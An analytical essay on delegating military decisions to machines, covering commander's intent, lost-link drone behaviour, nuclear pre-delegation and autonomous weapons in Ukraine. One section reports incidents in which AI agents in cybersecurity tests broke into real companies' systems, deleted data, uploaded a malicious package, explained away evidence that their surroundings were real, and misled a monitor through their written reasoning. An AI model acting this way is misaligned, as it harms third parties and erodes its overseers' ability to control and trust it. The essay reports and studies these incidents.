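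The U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* lists the seven principles on which the Army now bases mission command: competence, trust, shared understanding, mission orders, commander's intent, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Commander's intent is a short statement of the purpose and the desired end state, and disciplined initiative means acting on that purpose when no order fits. Risk acceptance falls partly on the superior, who has to accept some bad decisions by subordinates. In the same article, General Townsend, then head of the Army's training and doctrine command, admitted that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere" because their superiors praised it without practising it.

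NATO's definition of mission command combines "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution". The Defence Horizon article objects that this can leave subordinates with very little authority, since even the rigid Russian system leaves execution to the people at the front. Mission command differs from that system because it also lets subordinates make decisions.

### What a lieutenant knows that the order leaves out

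Suppose a lieutenant with a few armed drones receives this order:

> Stop enemy rocket launchers from firing on the bridge until our supply convoy has crossed, probably by 06:00. Stay in the valley east of the river. Attack nothing within 300 metres of the hospital. Keep harm to civilians low.

At 03:00 the radio is dead, and a drone's camera shows the convoy turning towards a ford eight kilometres to the north, outside the valley. The order no longer fits the situation. The lieutenant has trained with officers like the convoy's commander and can guess that the bridge is damaged. The lieutenant also knows that the order is meant to get supplies across the river, and so may send the drones north, or at least stop risking civilian lives for a bridge that nobody will use.

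Software can match some of this. A developer can test it thousands of times, and every copy will behave in much the same way, which no army can achieve with lieutenants. Software also does not panic or tire. But its training is a weaker guide in situations the training did not cover, and those are the situations where orders no longer suit the circumstances.

Purpose is harder to convey to a machine. A conventional control program can only follow its written rules, but a language model can read the order, notice that the convoy has moved and suggest covering the ford. Machines can therefore interpret intent to some extent, but it is uncertain whether a model will do so reliably when nobody can correct it.

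The lieutenant also has legal duties. An American soldier must obey lawful orders, but cannot excuse a crime by citing an order that any person of ordinary sense would have known to be unlawful. Programmers can write parts of the law into software as rules, such as a ban on attacking listed hospitals, but people still bear the legal duty because the law has no way to hold software to it.

Machines can reproduce only part of a subordinate's ability to refuse an order. Developers can give a machine a rule that makes it stop or train a model to decline harmful tasks, but a lieutenant can also refuse for a reason nobody anticipated. The lieutenant may then have to explain the decision to a court. A machine can keep a more complete record than any officer, but a court cannot punish it, so somebody else has to answer for what it did.

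### Signing the decision in advance

One way to make a person answerable for a machine's actions is to have them write down, before it leaves, what it may do. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) lists elements of a commander's intent that a future AI system could use: the task, places marked by coordinates, lawful targets, protected objects, the objective, and constraints such as no harm to civilians. A machine working alone would also need rules for when to abort the mission. Such orders would be much longer than orders for people, who can infer what their orders leave out.

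Devitt proposes recording the commander's instructions in an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directives in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. It would cover periods when a machine is out of contact, or acts too fast or too slowly for a person to follow. The directive would state the commander's goals and limits and describe the machine, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may perform, the legal framework, who is responsible for which function, and the records it must keep.

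Most of the work would take place before the directive is signed. The commander, lawyers, engineers and operators would run the system through simulated missions at a speed people can follow, slowing down a cyber defence that reacts in milliseconds and speeding up an undersea drone that does almost nothing for weeks. They would use these sessions to set the conditions under which the machine may act. Once deployed, the machine would compare what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive, act within the limits, and hand over its records when communications are restored. More senior commanders would have to understand the main decision points and accept ultimate responsibility.

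Devitt argues only that a justified autonomous weapon should have such a document, not that any particular weapon is justified. Signing the document does not by itself make a commander responsible. Responsibility requires freedom to decide, knowledge of the likely consequences and the ability to act, so a commander whose staff withheld a known fault would not be fully responsible for the result.

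Patients have used these directives since the 1970s, but Devitt concedes that extensive evidence shows they fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change too quickly to plan for. Devitt argues that planning for a machine is easier than planning for a dying patient, because designers can restrict the machine to a few functions.

That reply is fair for a torpedo sent to disable one ship, but the comparison has other weaknesses. A doctor can judge whether a patient's directive fits the situation, whereas a machine would both interpret and carry out its own directive. Patients also mostly use directives to refuse their own treatment, while a weapon's directive permits harm to people who have not agreed to it. The list of refusals is therefore the part of the medical model that transfers best, because it can set out what a machine must never do.

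### Turning one order into rules

The lieutenant's order shows how much such rules can cover. If the drones had to carry it out alone, a programmer might translate it like this.

| Part of the order | Rule that a machine can test | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the valley | Position is inside a list of coordinates | Jamming can falsify the position |
| Until about 06:00 | Permission to fire ends at 06:00 | The convoy may be late |
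| Until the convoy has crossed | A message confirms the crossing | No message arrives without a link |
| Enemy rocket launchers | Recognition score is above a threshold | Decoys and abandoned launchers |
| Nothing near the hospital | Target is over 300 metres from a mapped point | A hospital that has moved |
| Keep harm to civilians low | No shot if the camera detects a civilian | Whether a small risk is worth taking |
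| Get the supplies across | None | Where the convoy is crossing now |

The first rows are easy to test, though each depends on data that may be wrong. The recognition score needs more care. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that identifies an enemy truck with 95 percent confidence when the object is actually cardboard wheels built to fool it.

The civilian rule can be tested only because it is cruder than the order. The law of war forbids attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A limit of zero avoids that comparison, but if one farmer were nearby, it would stop the drones from hitting a launcher about to fire on a crowded bridge.

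From 03:00 the drones would keep guarding an empty bridge for three hours while obeying every rule in the table. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, which requires that lower goals keep serving higher ones and that somebody can reset them. By that definition, the commander would have lost control of the operation even though the drones never disobeyed.

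The programmer could instead remove the boundary and tell the drones to protect the convoy wherever it goes. The drones might then fly into another unit's area, or attack launchers beside a village that nobody had checked. Giving a machine a broad goal instead of tight boundaries keeps it useful when plans change, but also lets it do things its commander never considered.

Planners can ease this trade-off by approving alternatives, such as the ford, each with its own boundary. They can't approve every situation, because 20 yes-or-no conditions produce more than a million combinations. A sensible directive would therefore forbid firing in any situation it does not cover. This default protects civilians, but it may also prevent the drones from stopping a real launcher that is firing on the convoy.

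### The temptation to centralise

AI also makes delegation look less necessary, because a general may be able to see every platoon on a live map. James Johnson, writing for CSIS, expects better data to tempt such officers, whom he calls "tactical generals", into directing small units from afar. The generals have a reasonable case, since headquarters may know about a ceasefire, a friendly patrol or an airliner that a lieutenant doesn't know about.

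Johnson warns that junior officers who have always received detailed instructions will lack practice at making difficult decisions, which they will have to make if an enemy jams the radios. Machines may also have no useful instructions for working alone when the link fails, if their designers assumed that headquarters would always supply the next target. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* reports that the French army has already observed that centralising digital tools can slow or discourage initiative. The article recommends adjusting the degree of central control during an operation, such as tightening it to coordinate a large attack and loosening it afterwards. This approach is sound only if junior officers practise working alone often enough to take over at short notice.

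American doctrine favors delegation. The U.S. Army manual *ADP 6-0* denies that war is "a mechanical process that can be precisely controlled by machines". It makes mission command the Army's standard approach, although Townsend's remark suggests that practice lags behind doctrine.

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has a more centralised tradition, in which political commissars share authority with military commanders and Communist Party committees make major decisions collectively. The government's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. Chinese military media have repeatedly used the slogan "five incapables" to describe officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. This concern gives the PLA a reason to want software that makes decisions for weak junior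 commanders or lets senior commanders bypass them.

The contrast between Chinese and American command is easy to exaggerate. The Defence Horizon article notes that recent Chinese military thinkers have called for more flexibility and local initiative, supported by new technology, while a live map can tempt American generals, too, to take over their subordinates' decisions. Doctrine and slogans show what each army thinks it should do, but they are weak evidence of what its officers would do if their communications were jammed.

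### Always able, never without authority

Nuclear forces have faced the hardest version of this problem for seventy years. A government wants its weapons always to work when it gives a valid order and never to work without one. Most measures that serve one goal undermine the other, a conflict the political scientist Peter Feaver named the always/never dilemma.

In the 1950s a surprise attack on Washington could have killed the president, or cut his communications with the armed forces, before anyone ordered a response. President Dwight Eisenhower therefore authorised certain senior commanders in 1957 to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or no means to obtain his decision. Detailed instructions followed in 1959. This was pre-delegated authority in the full sense. Unlike the bomber crews of Midnight Hammer, who followed a script, a commander would have had to judge whether an attack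 was real and whether the president was out of reach.

Pre-delegation makes it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation by destroying the capital, but it also means that a mistaken or reckless commander could start a nuclear war. In 1962 the United States began fitting coded locks to its nuclear weapons in Europe, so that troops could not use them without a code from higher authority. The locks made unauthorized use harder, but they also made authorized use less certain, since a unit that can't receive the code can't fire. For most of the Cold War, American missile submarines carried no such locks, partly because a submerged boat might be unable to receive messages.

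Requiring several people to agree has a similar effect. Suppose one officer would correctly approve a justified launch 95 percent of the time and wrongly approve an unjustified one 10 percent of the time. If two officers judge independently and must agree, the chance of a wrong launch falls to 1 percent, and the chance of a justified one falls to about 90 percent. With three officers, the chances are 0.1 percent and about 86 percent. The benefit depends on independent judgment, so three copies of the same software add little because they tend to make the same mistakes.

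### The submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the captains had oral instructions to use it if the Americans attacked and breached the hull. On 27 October, at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships cornered one of the submarines, B-59.

The US Navy's procedure for signalling a submarine to surface was to drop four or five harmless explosive charges. Washington sent the procedure to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the submarine captains later said they never received it. The signals sounded like an attack to the crew.

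Witnesses gave different accounts of what happened next. The National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov* gives the account of B-59's radio intelligence officer. The National Security Archive (2022) published a 2012 account by Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, and a 1997 speech by Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, who was aboard B-59.

| Witness | Where the crisis came | What the captain ordered | How it ended |
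|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | Underwater, after hours of explosions | Make the nuclear torpedo ready | He consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, then surfaced |
| Ketov | On the surface at night, under searchlights and gunfire | An urgent dive and preparation of the torpedo | Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back |
| Arkhipov | On the surface at night | No nuclear order mentioned | Within minutes it became clear that the aircraft were firing past them |

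None of these witnesses is fully satisfactory. Orlov was aboard but not on the conning tower, where Ketov places the crisis. Ketov was on a different submarine. Arkhipov was there, but he gave his speech to defend the navy's reputation, avoided the word "nuclear" except when quoting a headline, and described only what the captain could have done. In Ketov's version, the order never reached the torpedo officer, partly because a signalman and his equipment blocked the stairs. The National Interest's *The Cuban Missile Crisis (Thanks to 1 Submarine)* notes that some people regard the order as a brief loss of temper, and that the warhead needed preparation before use. It also says that Arkhipov was entitled to a say in the launch, whereas the National Security Archive says that in war the captain was certainly authorised to use his weapons.

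The accounts of Orlov and Ketov agree on the cause. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war might already have begun. In Orlov's version, Savitsky had also failed to reach the General Staff, the temperature aboard was at least 45°C, and men were fainting from bad air.

Losing contact is poor evidence of war, because submarines lose contact in peacetime too. Suppose a captain thinks there is a 1 percent chance that war has started, and that headquarters would be unreachable on 90 percent of days in a war and 5 percent of days in peace. Silence then raises the chance of war to 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15 percent, so a captain who treated silence as proof of war would be wrong about 85 percent of the time.

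People often cite B-59 as an argument for keeping humans in control, and in Ketov's account Arkhipov did recognise something that no standing order had mentioned. The case also supports the argument for delegating to machines. The Americans had not breached the hull, so the reported condition for using the torpedo was not met. A machine with a working hull sensor and that single rule would not have fired, while the human captain came close to breaking the rule. But the same machine would have fired if a collision with a destroyer had torn the hull open.

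### How well AI agents keep to their task

The machine in that comparison follows its rule exactly, but modern AI agents interpret their instructions and do not always stay within them. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests.

In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of text by attacking a fictional target. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. They did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. The models worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

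One model, Claude Opus 4.7, failed to find the text on its target and then came across a real company with almost the same name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and it downloaded user records and deleted an account. Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with extra information to see what would have stopped the model.

| Information added | Replays in which the model accessed the real company's system | Replays with scanning, changes to data or attempts to get past a login |
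|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A forceful prohibition from the operator | 0% | 0% |

Further proof that the company was real hardly changed the model's behavior, but a clear prohibition did. When researchers asked the model whether it had authority to access the system, it said yes 75 percent of the time. When they then asked who had granted that authority, it always admitted that nobody had. Before acting on an order, an officer is supposed to notice if they can't name its source.

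Giving a model permission to stop also helped. An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down after 24 hours, went looking for it and broke into neighbouring systems. It stopped once it recognised a real company, but in replays from that point it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. Anthropic then changed the instructions so that the model could end an impossible task without penalty. In replays from around when it found its target gone, it gave up within four steps every time. In replays from a later point, when it was already reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten steps only 40 percent of the time. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort eight times, but the abort command did not work, and the model went on to break into an outside system.

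The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), largely accepted these statements. The September assessment withdrew that interpretation and found that the model had explained away strong evidence that its surroundings were real so that it could continue, and that only unambiguous proof made it stop. The written reasoning also misled a monitoring program, which flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about half when it could not.

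These incidents were rare. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of model activity and found no others as severe, though most of those records did not come from tests of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate British test in which the testers gave Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, not by accident, and it still took unauthorised actions.

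In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. The program that ran these tests was designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the newer models misbehaved only after correctly stating that the situation was fake. The figures are therefore much more useful for comparing models than for predicting their behaviour in real use.

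### From test networks to weapons

These percentages do not apply to weapons. Anthropic had told the models to carry out cyberattacks and had removed the safeguards used in its public products. The models could also invent new methods, such as registering an email address under a false identity. A drone whose software can only fly, search, fire and return has far fewer ways to exceed its orders. It typically fails by applying a permitted action to the wrong object.

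The incidents are more relevant to the language-model agents that armed forces are adding to their headquarters, because these agents also work through long tasks with many tools. An agent that has to find 50 targets and can confirm only 40 is in a similar position to a model whose test machine has disappeared. If nobody has told it that 40 is an acceptable answer, it may lower its standard of proof for the other ten. Anthropic's replays suggest two easy precautions, which are to give the agent an explicit list of what it must leave alone and a working way to report that the task can't be done.

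The comparison is looser for armed drones, but a drone sent to strike a launcher that has driven away also has a task it cannot complete. Its directive should allow it to return without firing, and its commander should not count that as a failure.

Written instructions are not enough for either kind of system. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test network had been properly cut off from the internet. A weapon has to operate in the real world, so nobody can isolate it that way. The nearest equivalent is a separate, simpler mechanism that blocks the weapon from firing outside its permitted area and hours, regardless of the targeting software's output.

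## What a machine does when its link fails

When an uncrewed aircraft loses contact with its operator in flight, often with a warhead on board, its software follows a programmed response that engineers call lost-link behaviour. Someone chose that response before take-off, so it is another way of delegating a decision in advance. How well it works depends on why the link failed and what the aircraft can still sense.

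### How links fail

A jammer broadcasts strong radio noise on the frequencies that carry an operator's commands or a satellite's navigation signals. Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 study for CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reports that Russia uses portable jammers to protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and large ones with their own generators to cover much wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers often disrupt its drones too.

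A small jammer near a drone can drown out a distant operator's signal because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the jammer is 300 metres from the drone, the operator is 15 kilometres away, and both transmit with the same power, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 2,500 times stronger than the operator's. Radios that hop between frequencies can avoid only some of this interference.

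Hills and buildings also block radio signals, and so does the curve of the Earth. Over flat ground, two antennas at heights of *h*₁ and *h*₂ metres can reach each other up to a distance, in kilometres, of about

4.1 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂).

An operator with a four-metre antenna can communicate with a drone flying at 100 metres from up to 49 kilometres away. If the target is 30 kilometres away, the operator loses contact when the drone drops below about 28 metres in its attack dive. A second drone flying higher can relay the signal, if the unit has one available.

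Satellite links work beyond the horizon but depend on a company's network. During a worldwide Starlink outage in July 2025, Ukrainian units along the front lost their connections for about two and a half hours. Commanders also cut links on purpose, because an enemy can locate anyone who transmits.

Losing the command link is different from losing navigation. A drone can fly home without an operator if it knows its position, and an operator can steer it to its target by camera if satellite navigation fails. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) describes Russian long-range drones that compare the ground below with stored pictures, which makes them less dependent on satellite signals that Ukraine can jam. This helps a drone navigate but does not help it determine whether its orders still apply.

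A drone with poor sensor data should be less free to attack, even if its link and navigation both work. In fog, for example, it may reach the right coordinates but be unable to tell a rocket launcher from a bus.

An enemy can also combine these failures. Iran captured an American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone in December 2011. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that Iran had jammed the command link, which put the aircraft on autopilot, and then sent false satellite signals that led it to land in Iran as if it were at its home base. American officials blamed a malfunction. Whichever account is right, a machine that returns home automatically may land in the wrong place if its position estimate is wrong.

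### Five things a drone can do

Suppose the lieutenant's drone loses its link on the way to attack a rocket launcher. Its programmers could have chosen any of the following responses.

| Behaviour | Human decision behind it | Cost to the mission | Who might be wrongly harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Somebody chose a route and a landing place | The launcher survives | People or aircraft along the route |
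| Loiter until the link returns | Somebody chose a waiting area and a time limit | Fuel, surprise and perhaps the drone | People below if it crashes |
| Land or self-destruct | Somebody chose where it may come down | The drone, which the enemy may recover | People below, or whoever finds the warhead |
| Continue to the selected target | An operator selected this launcher | Little, if the launcher is still there | Anyone who has since come near it |
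| Search a set area for targets | A commander approved an area, a period and a type of target | Shots wasted on decoys | Anyone who looks like a target |

Returning home harms the fewest people, but it lets an enemy stop an attack by jamming the link. The machine can also fail to return. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter lost its link over Maryland, did not turn back as programmed and flew 37 kilometres, into restricted airspace near Washington, before operators regained control. The Navy blamed a software fault.

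Loitering suits short interruptions. Some drones instead fly straight on to try to leave the jammed area. The VGI-9, a Ukrainian guidance system, shows the pilot how badly noise is affecting the signal, and the pilot can then switch on a "cruise control" that holds height, speed and direction. This gets the drone through the jamming without letting it attack anything, but it may also carry an armed drone over people nobody has checked.

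A drone that loses its link can safely self-destruct over an empty field but not over a city. To tell the difference, it would need a reliable position and a current map, and the jamming that cut its link may also have disrupted its navigation.

Under US policy, none of the first three behaviours makes a weapon autonomous, because the drone does not choose what to attack. A drone that continues to the launcher an operator selected is semi-autonomous. It becomes autonomous if it is allowed to search for launchers and choose which to attack, even within a small area and for a short time.

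The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is a poor measure of danger. An autonomous drone that hunts for warships in an empty stretch of sea may threaten very few civilians, while a semi-autonomous one may strike a car half an hour after its operator last saw who was inside. A drone that dives at whatever lies below when its link fails may not count as selecting a target, even though the law of war forbids attacks that are not aimed at a specific military objective.

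Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, describe three ways to control autonomous weapons. People can limit the weapon itself, for example by area, time and kind of target. They can limit the environment, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians. They can also supervise the weapon and intervene. A broken link removes supervision completely, leaving only the limits on the weapon and the environment. Boulanin and colleagues add that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. The user's approval covers less of what the weapon does as the search area grows and the search lasts longer.

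### How an approval ages

A strike approval rests on facts, such as that the launcher is in the field and that nobody lives nearby. If those facts change at a constant average rate *m*, the chance that they all still hold after time *t* is

exp(−*mt*).

In a hypothetical case where *m* is 0.02 per minute, one change occurs every 50 minutes on average. The chance that nothing has changed after 30 minutes is exp(−0.6), or about 55 percent. A drone that attacks half an hour after losing its link therefore has about a 45 percent chance of acting on outdated information.

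By the same formula, an approval must expire after 0.051/*m* if a commander wants at least a 95 percent chance that the facts still hold. The rates below are invented too.

| Target | Changes per minute, *m* | Facts still hold after 5 minutes | After 30 minutes | Time until the chance falls to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radar in empty country | 0.00005 | 99.98% | 99.9% | 17 hours |
| Launcher in a field | 0.02 | 90% | 55% | 2.6 minutes |
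| Vehicle in a town | 0.2 | 37% | 0.2% | 15 seconds |

A single time limit for all three would be either too short to be useful for the radar or too long to be safe for the vehicle. The rate of change also depends on the surroundings, and the rates of independent changes add up. A radar that never moves but stands beside a market may therefore need a limit almost as short as the vehicle's, because shoppers come and go.

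A drone's own camera can slow this ageing. Suppose the camera could detect 0.015 of the 0.02 changes per minute around the launcher, including the launcher driving away or a family walking past. It would miss the other 0.005, such as the crew surrendering by radio. If the camera caught every visible change, the chance that the approval was still sound after 30 minutes would rise from 55 to 86 percent. It couldn't rise further without a link, because the camera can't detect a cancelled order either.

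Conditions do not change at a constant rate. A school may be empty at 07:55 and full at 08:05, so an approval given at 07:55 can be wrong within ten minutes. The formula also assumes the approval was right when it was given. If there was a 10 percent chance that the "launcher" was a lorry, the 55 percent falls to 49.

Designers also turn to autonomy because a target can move after a human approves the attack. In the 1980s the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk missile for attacking Soviet ships beyond the horizon. At 900 kilometres an hour, a missile takes half an hour to fly 450 kilometres. In that time a warship travelling at 30 knots can reach any point in an area of about 2,400 square kilometres. The missile therefore had to search for its target when it arrived, and it might find a merchant ship instead. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* that the Navy retired the missile in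 the 1990s without ever firing it in combat.

### Terminal guidance and fibre-optic cable

Most drones in Ukraine have avoided this problem by relying on a person almost until impact. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from mid-2026, estimates that drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. It also finds that one strike with a small first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot flies by watching its camera feed, typically takes three to six people. If jamming or terrain breaks the link, most of these drones crash or drift off course.

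One remedy for jamming is a fibre-optic drone, which unrolls a thin glass fibre behind it to carry commands and video, so there is no radio signal to jam. Russian units used such drones heavily in the Kursk region in late 2024 and early 2025, and both sides now fly them. The pilot can still see the target and break off the attack, so an army can keep using the drone under jamming without making it autonomous. But the fibre can snag or break, and a long spool adds weight, which reduces the drone's payload and endurance, as CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) points out.

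The other common remedy is terminal guidance, also called last-mile guidance. The pilot flies the drone towards the enemy, finds a target and locks on to it by flipping a switch. Software on the drone then tracks the object in the camera image and steers towards it. The pilot of a VGI-9 drone can still make small corrections if the link works, but the drone finishes the attack even without it.

This works against portable jammers because the drone is within their range only briefly. A drone that locks on from a kilometre away at 100 kilometres an hour hits 36 seconds later and spends only about 11 seconds inside a jamming radius of 300 metres. At the rate invented for the launcher, there is also a 99 percent chance that the facts behind the approval still hold after 36 seconds. For the vehicle in a town, the chance is 89 percent, so even a short unsupervised flight carries some risk there.

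Terminal guidance cannot help a drone that loses its link before locking on to a target. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes a Russian FPV drone with this technology that Ukrainian jamming brought down in the Kherson region before it reached its target. Long-range jammers are therefore still useful, because they can break the link while the pilot is searching for a target.

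The software can also follow the wrong object. Russia's cheap Molniya drone tracks a moving shape that contrasts with its background, without recognising what the shape is. If a bus drives in front of the truck the operator chose, the tracker could plausibly switch to the bus. The design would still count as semi-autonomous under US policy, because its makers meant it to hit only the selected target, even though no person would have selected the bus.

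### How much the guidance helps

The best-known estimate of the benefit comes from CSIS's Ukraine study, in which autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Several people in different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but they use or sell the systems, and the figures did not come from a trial that compared similar pilots attacking similar targets.

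The study describes the gain as three to four times, but its figures give a range of 3.5 to eight times. The gain is smaller for highly skilled pilots, who succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without the guidance, so their improvement would be between 1.4 and 2.7 times. A success means a hit within a "reasonable radius", which may damage a tank without destroying it.

Even the lower estimates matter to an army short of drones and pilots. A unit needs nearly seven drones on average for one hit at a 15 percent success rate, and 1.3 at 75 percent. This roughly agrees with the study's statement that one or two drones can now do work that used to take eight or nine.

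More detailed figures come from manufacturers and deserve more caution. The company behind a module called ZIR says it locks on from one kilometre, hits within about 90 centimetres and can follow vehicles at up to 64 kilometres an hour. Manufacturers say the VGI-9 can hit targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. A manufacturer can test in clear weather, on an uncluttered road and with a cooperative driver, but those conditions may not exist at the front.

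The technology has spread quickly from a small base. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million it built that year. By 2026 every mass-produced version of the Molniya had basic terminal guidance, and Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025 alone. In August 2026 the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal cited an analyst in one of Ukraine's drone regiments as saying that the country was increasingly using drones that can complete a mission after jamming cuts them off.

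People still do most of the flying. In the Norwegian engineering magazine article *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, Valle (2026) describes drones that pilots steer by hand until neural networks take over for the last stretch. УНН (2026) likewise concludes in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* that AI cannot yet fully replace the operator.

### The V2U and the drones over Kyiv

Russia's V2U is the clearest known exception. It is a small winged drone with a warhead of up to three kilograms and an estimated range of 40 to 60 kilometres. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for running AI models, on a Chinese circuit board inside the drone. The agency says the V2U can search for and select targets by itself.

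Russia's V2U drone navigates partly by measuring its height above the ground with a laser. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* explains that a drone in low, level flight can match the rise and fall of the terrain against a stored map. The V2U then looks for objects that resemble stored images of tanks, artillery and air defences. A drone that attacks whatever matches is autonomous under US policy.

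V2U drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained modems for mobile-phone networks, but CSIS reports that those recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. This is the best evidence that nobody controls the V2U in flight, because without a link an operator could not have chosen a target for the later drones or called them off after launch.

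The evidence about particular attacks is weaker. According to the same study, seven V2Us left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, then circled and attacked together. The study attributes this to a decision by the group, but drones recovered the following month still had modems, so an operator could have been involved. The idea that V2Us recognise each other by markings painted on their wings is an inference from photographs, as the study acknowledges. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in an AI incident database, draws on Ukrainian press reports that V2Us injured people at a market.

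Two CSIS publications that Bondar wrote or co-wrote seem to disagree about whether anyone has fielded a fully autonomous system. The Russia study concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". *Defining Autonomy* says no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, although it too says that Russia has come closest with the V2U. The disagreement is mostly about definitions. *Defining Autonomy* reserves the term for a machine that receives a goal and works out its own route, target and method of attack. The V2U may fall short of that and still meet the Pentagon's less demanding definition.

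Similar technology has since turned up in other Russian drones. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found another Jetson Orin in the wreckage, with unencrypted recognition software. The readable code is good evidence of what the drone could recognise, but weaker evidence of who chose the target that day, because the same computer can also guide a drone to a target that a pilot picked.

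Reports from early December 2026 describe more troubling lost-link behaviour in Russian drones. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be* (Stanovych, 2026) cites Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to President Zelenskyy, who says that electronic warfare can neither bring these drones down nor redirect them. He described two programs in a Financial Times report of 3 December, which the Ukrainian site vlasti.net summarised. Under the standard program, a drone that encounters jamming keeps looking for a target as long as it has fuel, while under the other it strikes anywhere.

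On the day of that report, a jet-powered drone hit the roof of a shopping centre in Kyiv and killed at least four people, and another killed one person in a block of flats. The day before, a drone had damaged a car park beside the national opera house. The reports do not establish which strikes followed jamming, and Beskrestnov speaks for one side in the war. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, confirms that the 2 December attack included drones with autonomous guidance, and cites an analyst who thinks Russia is using Ukrainian cities to test and calibrate these drones.

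If Beskrestnov is right, defenders must choose whether to jam a drone that is heading for a power station, knowing that this may save the station but send the drone into a block of flats. The person who chose the lost-link program bears much of the responsibility for that outcome, because defenders would not have faced this choice if the drone had been programmed to disarm itself or fly on into open country.

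Russia is also working to keep operators connected to their drones. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, reports on long-range Russian drones with cameras and mesh radio networks, in which each drone can relay signals for the others. This lets a distant operator watch the approach and choose what to hit. A working link does not by itself protect civilians, because the operator may choose to attack them.

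### Delta, and what a cut-off drone cannot know

Ukraine connects its forces mainly through Delta, software that began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It now combines drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensor data, civilian reports and allied intelligence into a shared picture of the battlefield. It helps units identify friendly forces and keep their drones out of each other's way. CSIS estimates that Ukraine flies around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones every month, which would be unmanageable without such a system.

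Delta makes a lost link less likely to confuse the units that stay connected, but it also makes the loss more dangerous. Suppose a Ukrainian patrol enters a wood at 14:10 and appears on every connected unit's map. A drone that lost its link at 14:00 still has the old map, on which anyone in the wood is an enemy. The more a force relies on shared information to avoid shooting its own people, the less it should allow a machine to do when cut off from that information.

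### CODE and later trials

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began working on this problem before the war in Ukraine made it urgent, through a programme called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE). A single commander would give objectives to a group of aircraft, instead of each aircraft having a pilot and several assistants. The aircraft would divide the work by exchanging short messages with one another.

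In early 2019 DARPA tested the software for three weeks at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, with up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones. A person supervised them at first. The organisers then cut off their outside communications and satellite navigation for long periods. The aircraft kept to the plan, searched for targets and made mock attacks on them, including some not in the plan, while a simulated air-defence network opposed them.

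CODE showed that a group of aircraft can keep cooperating after it loses contact with its commander. It showed much less about the risk of harming the wrong people, because a desert test range contains few things that a drone might mistake for a target. DARPA's announcement gave no rate of mistaken attacks, a figure that a force would need before using the software in a populated area.

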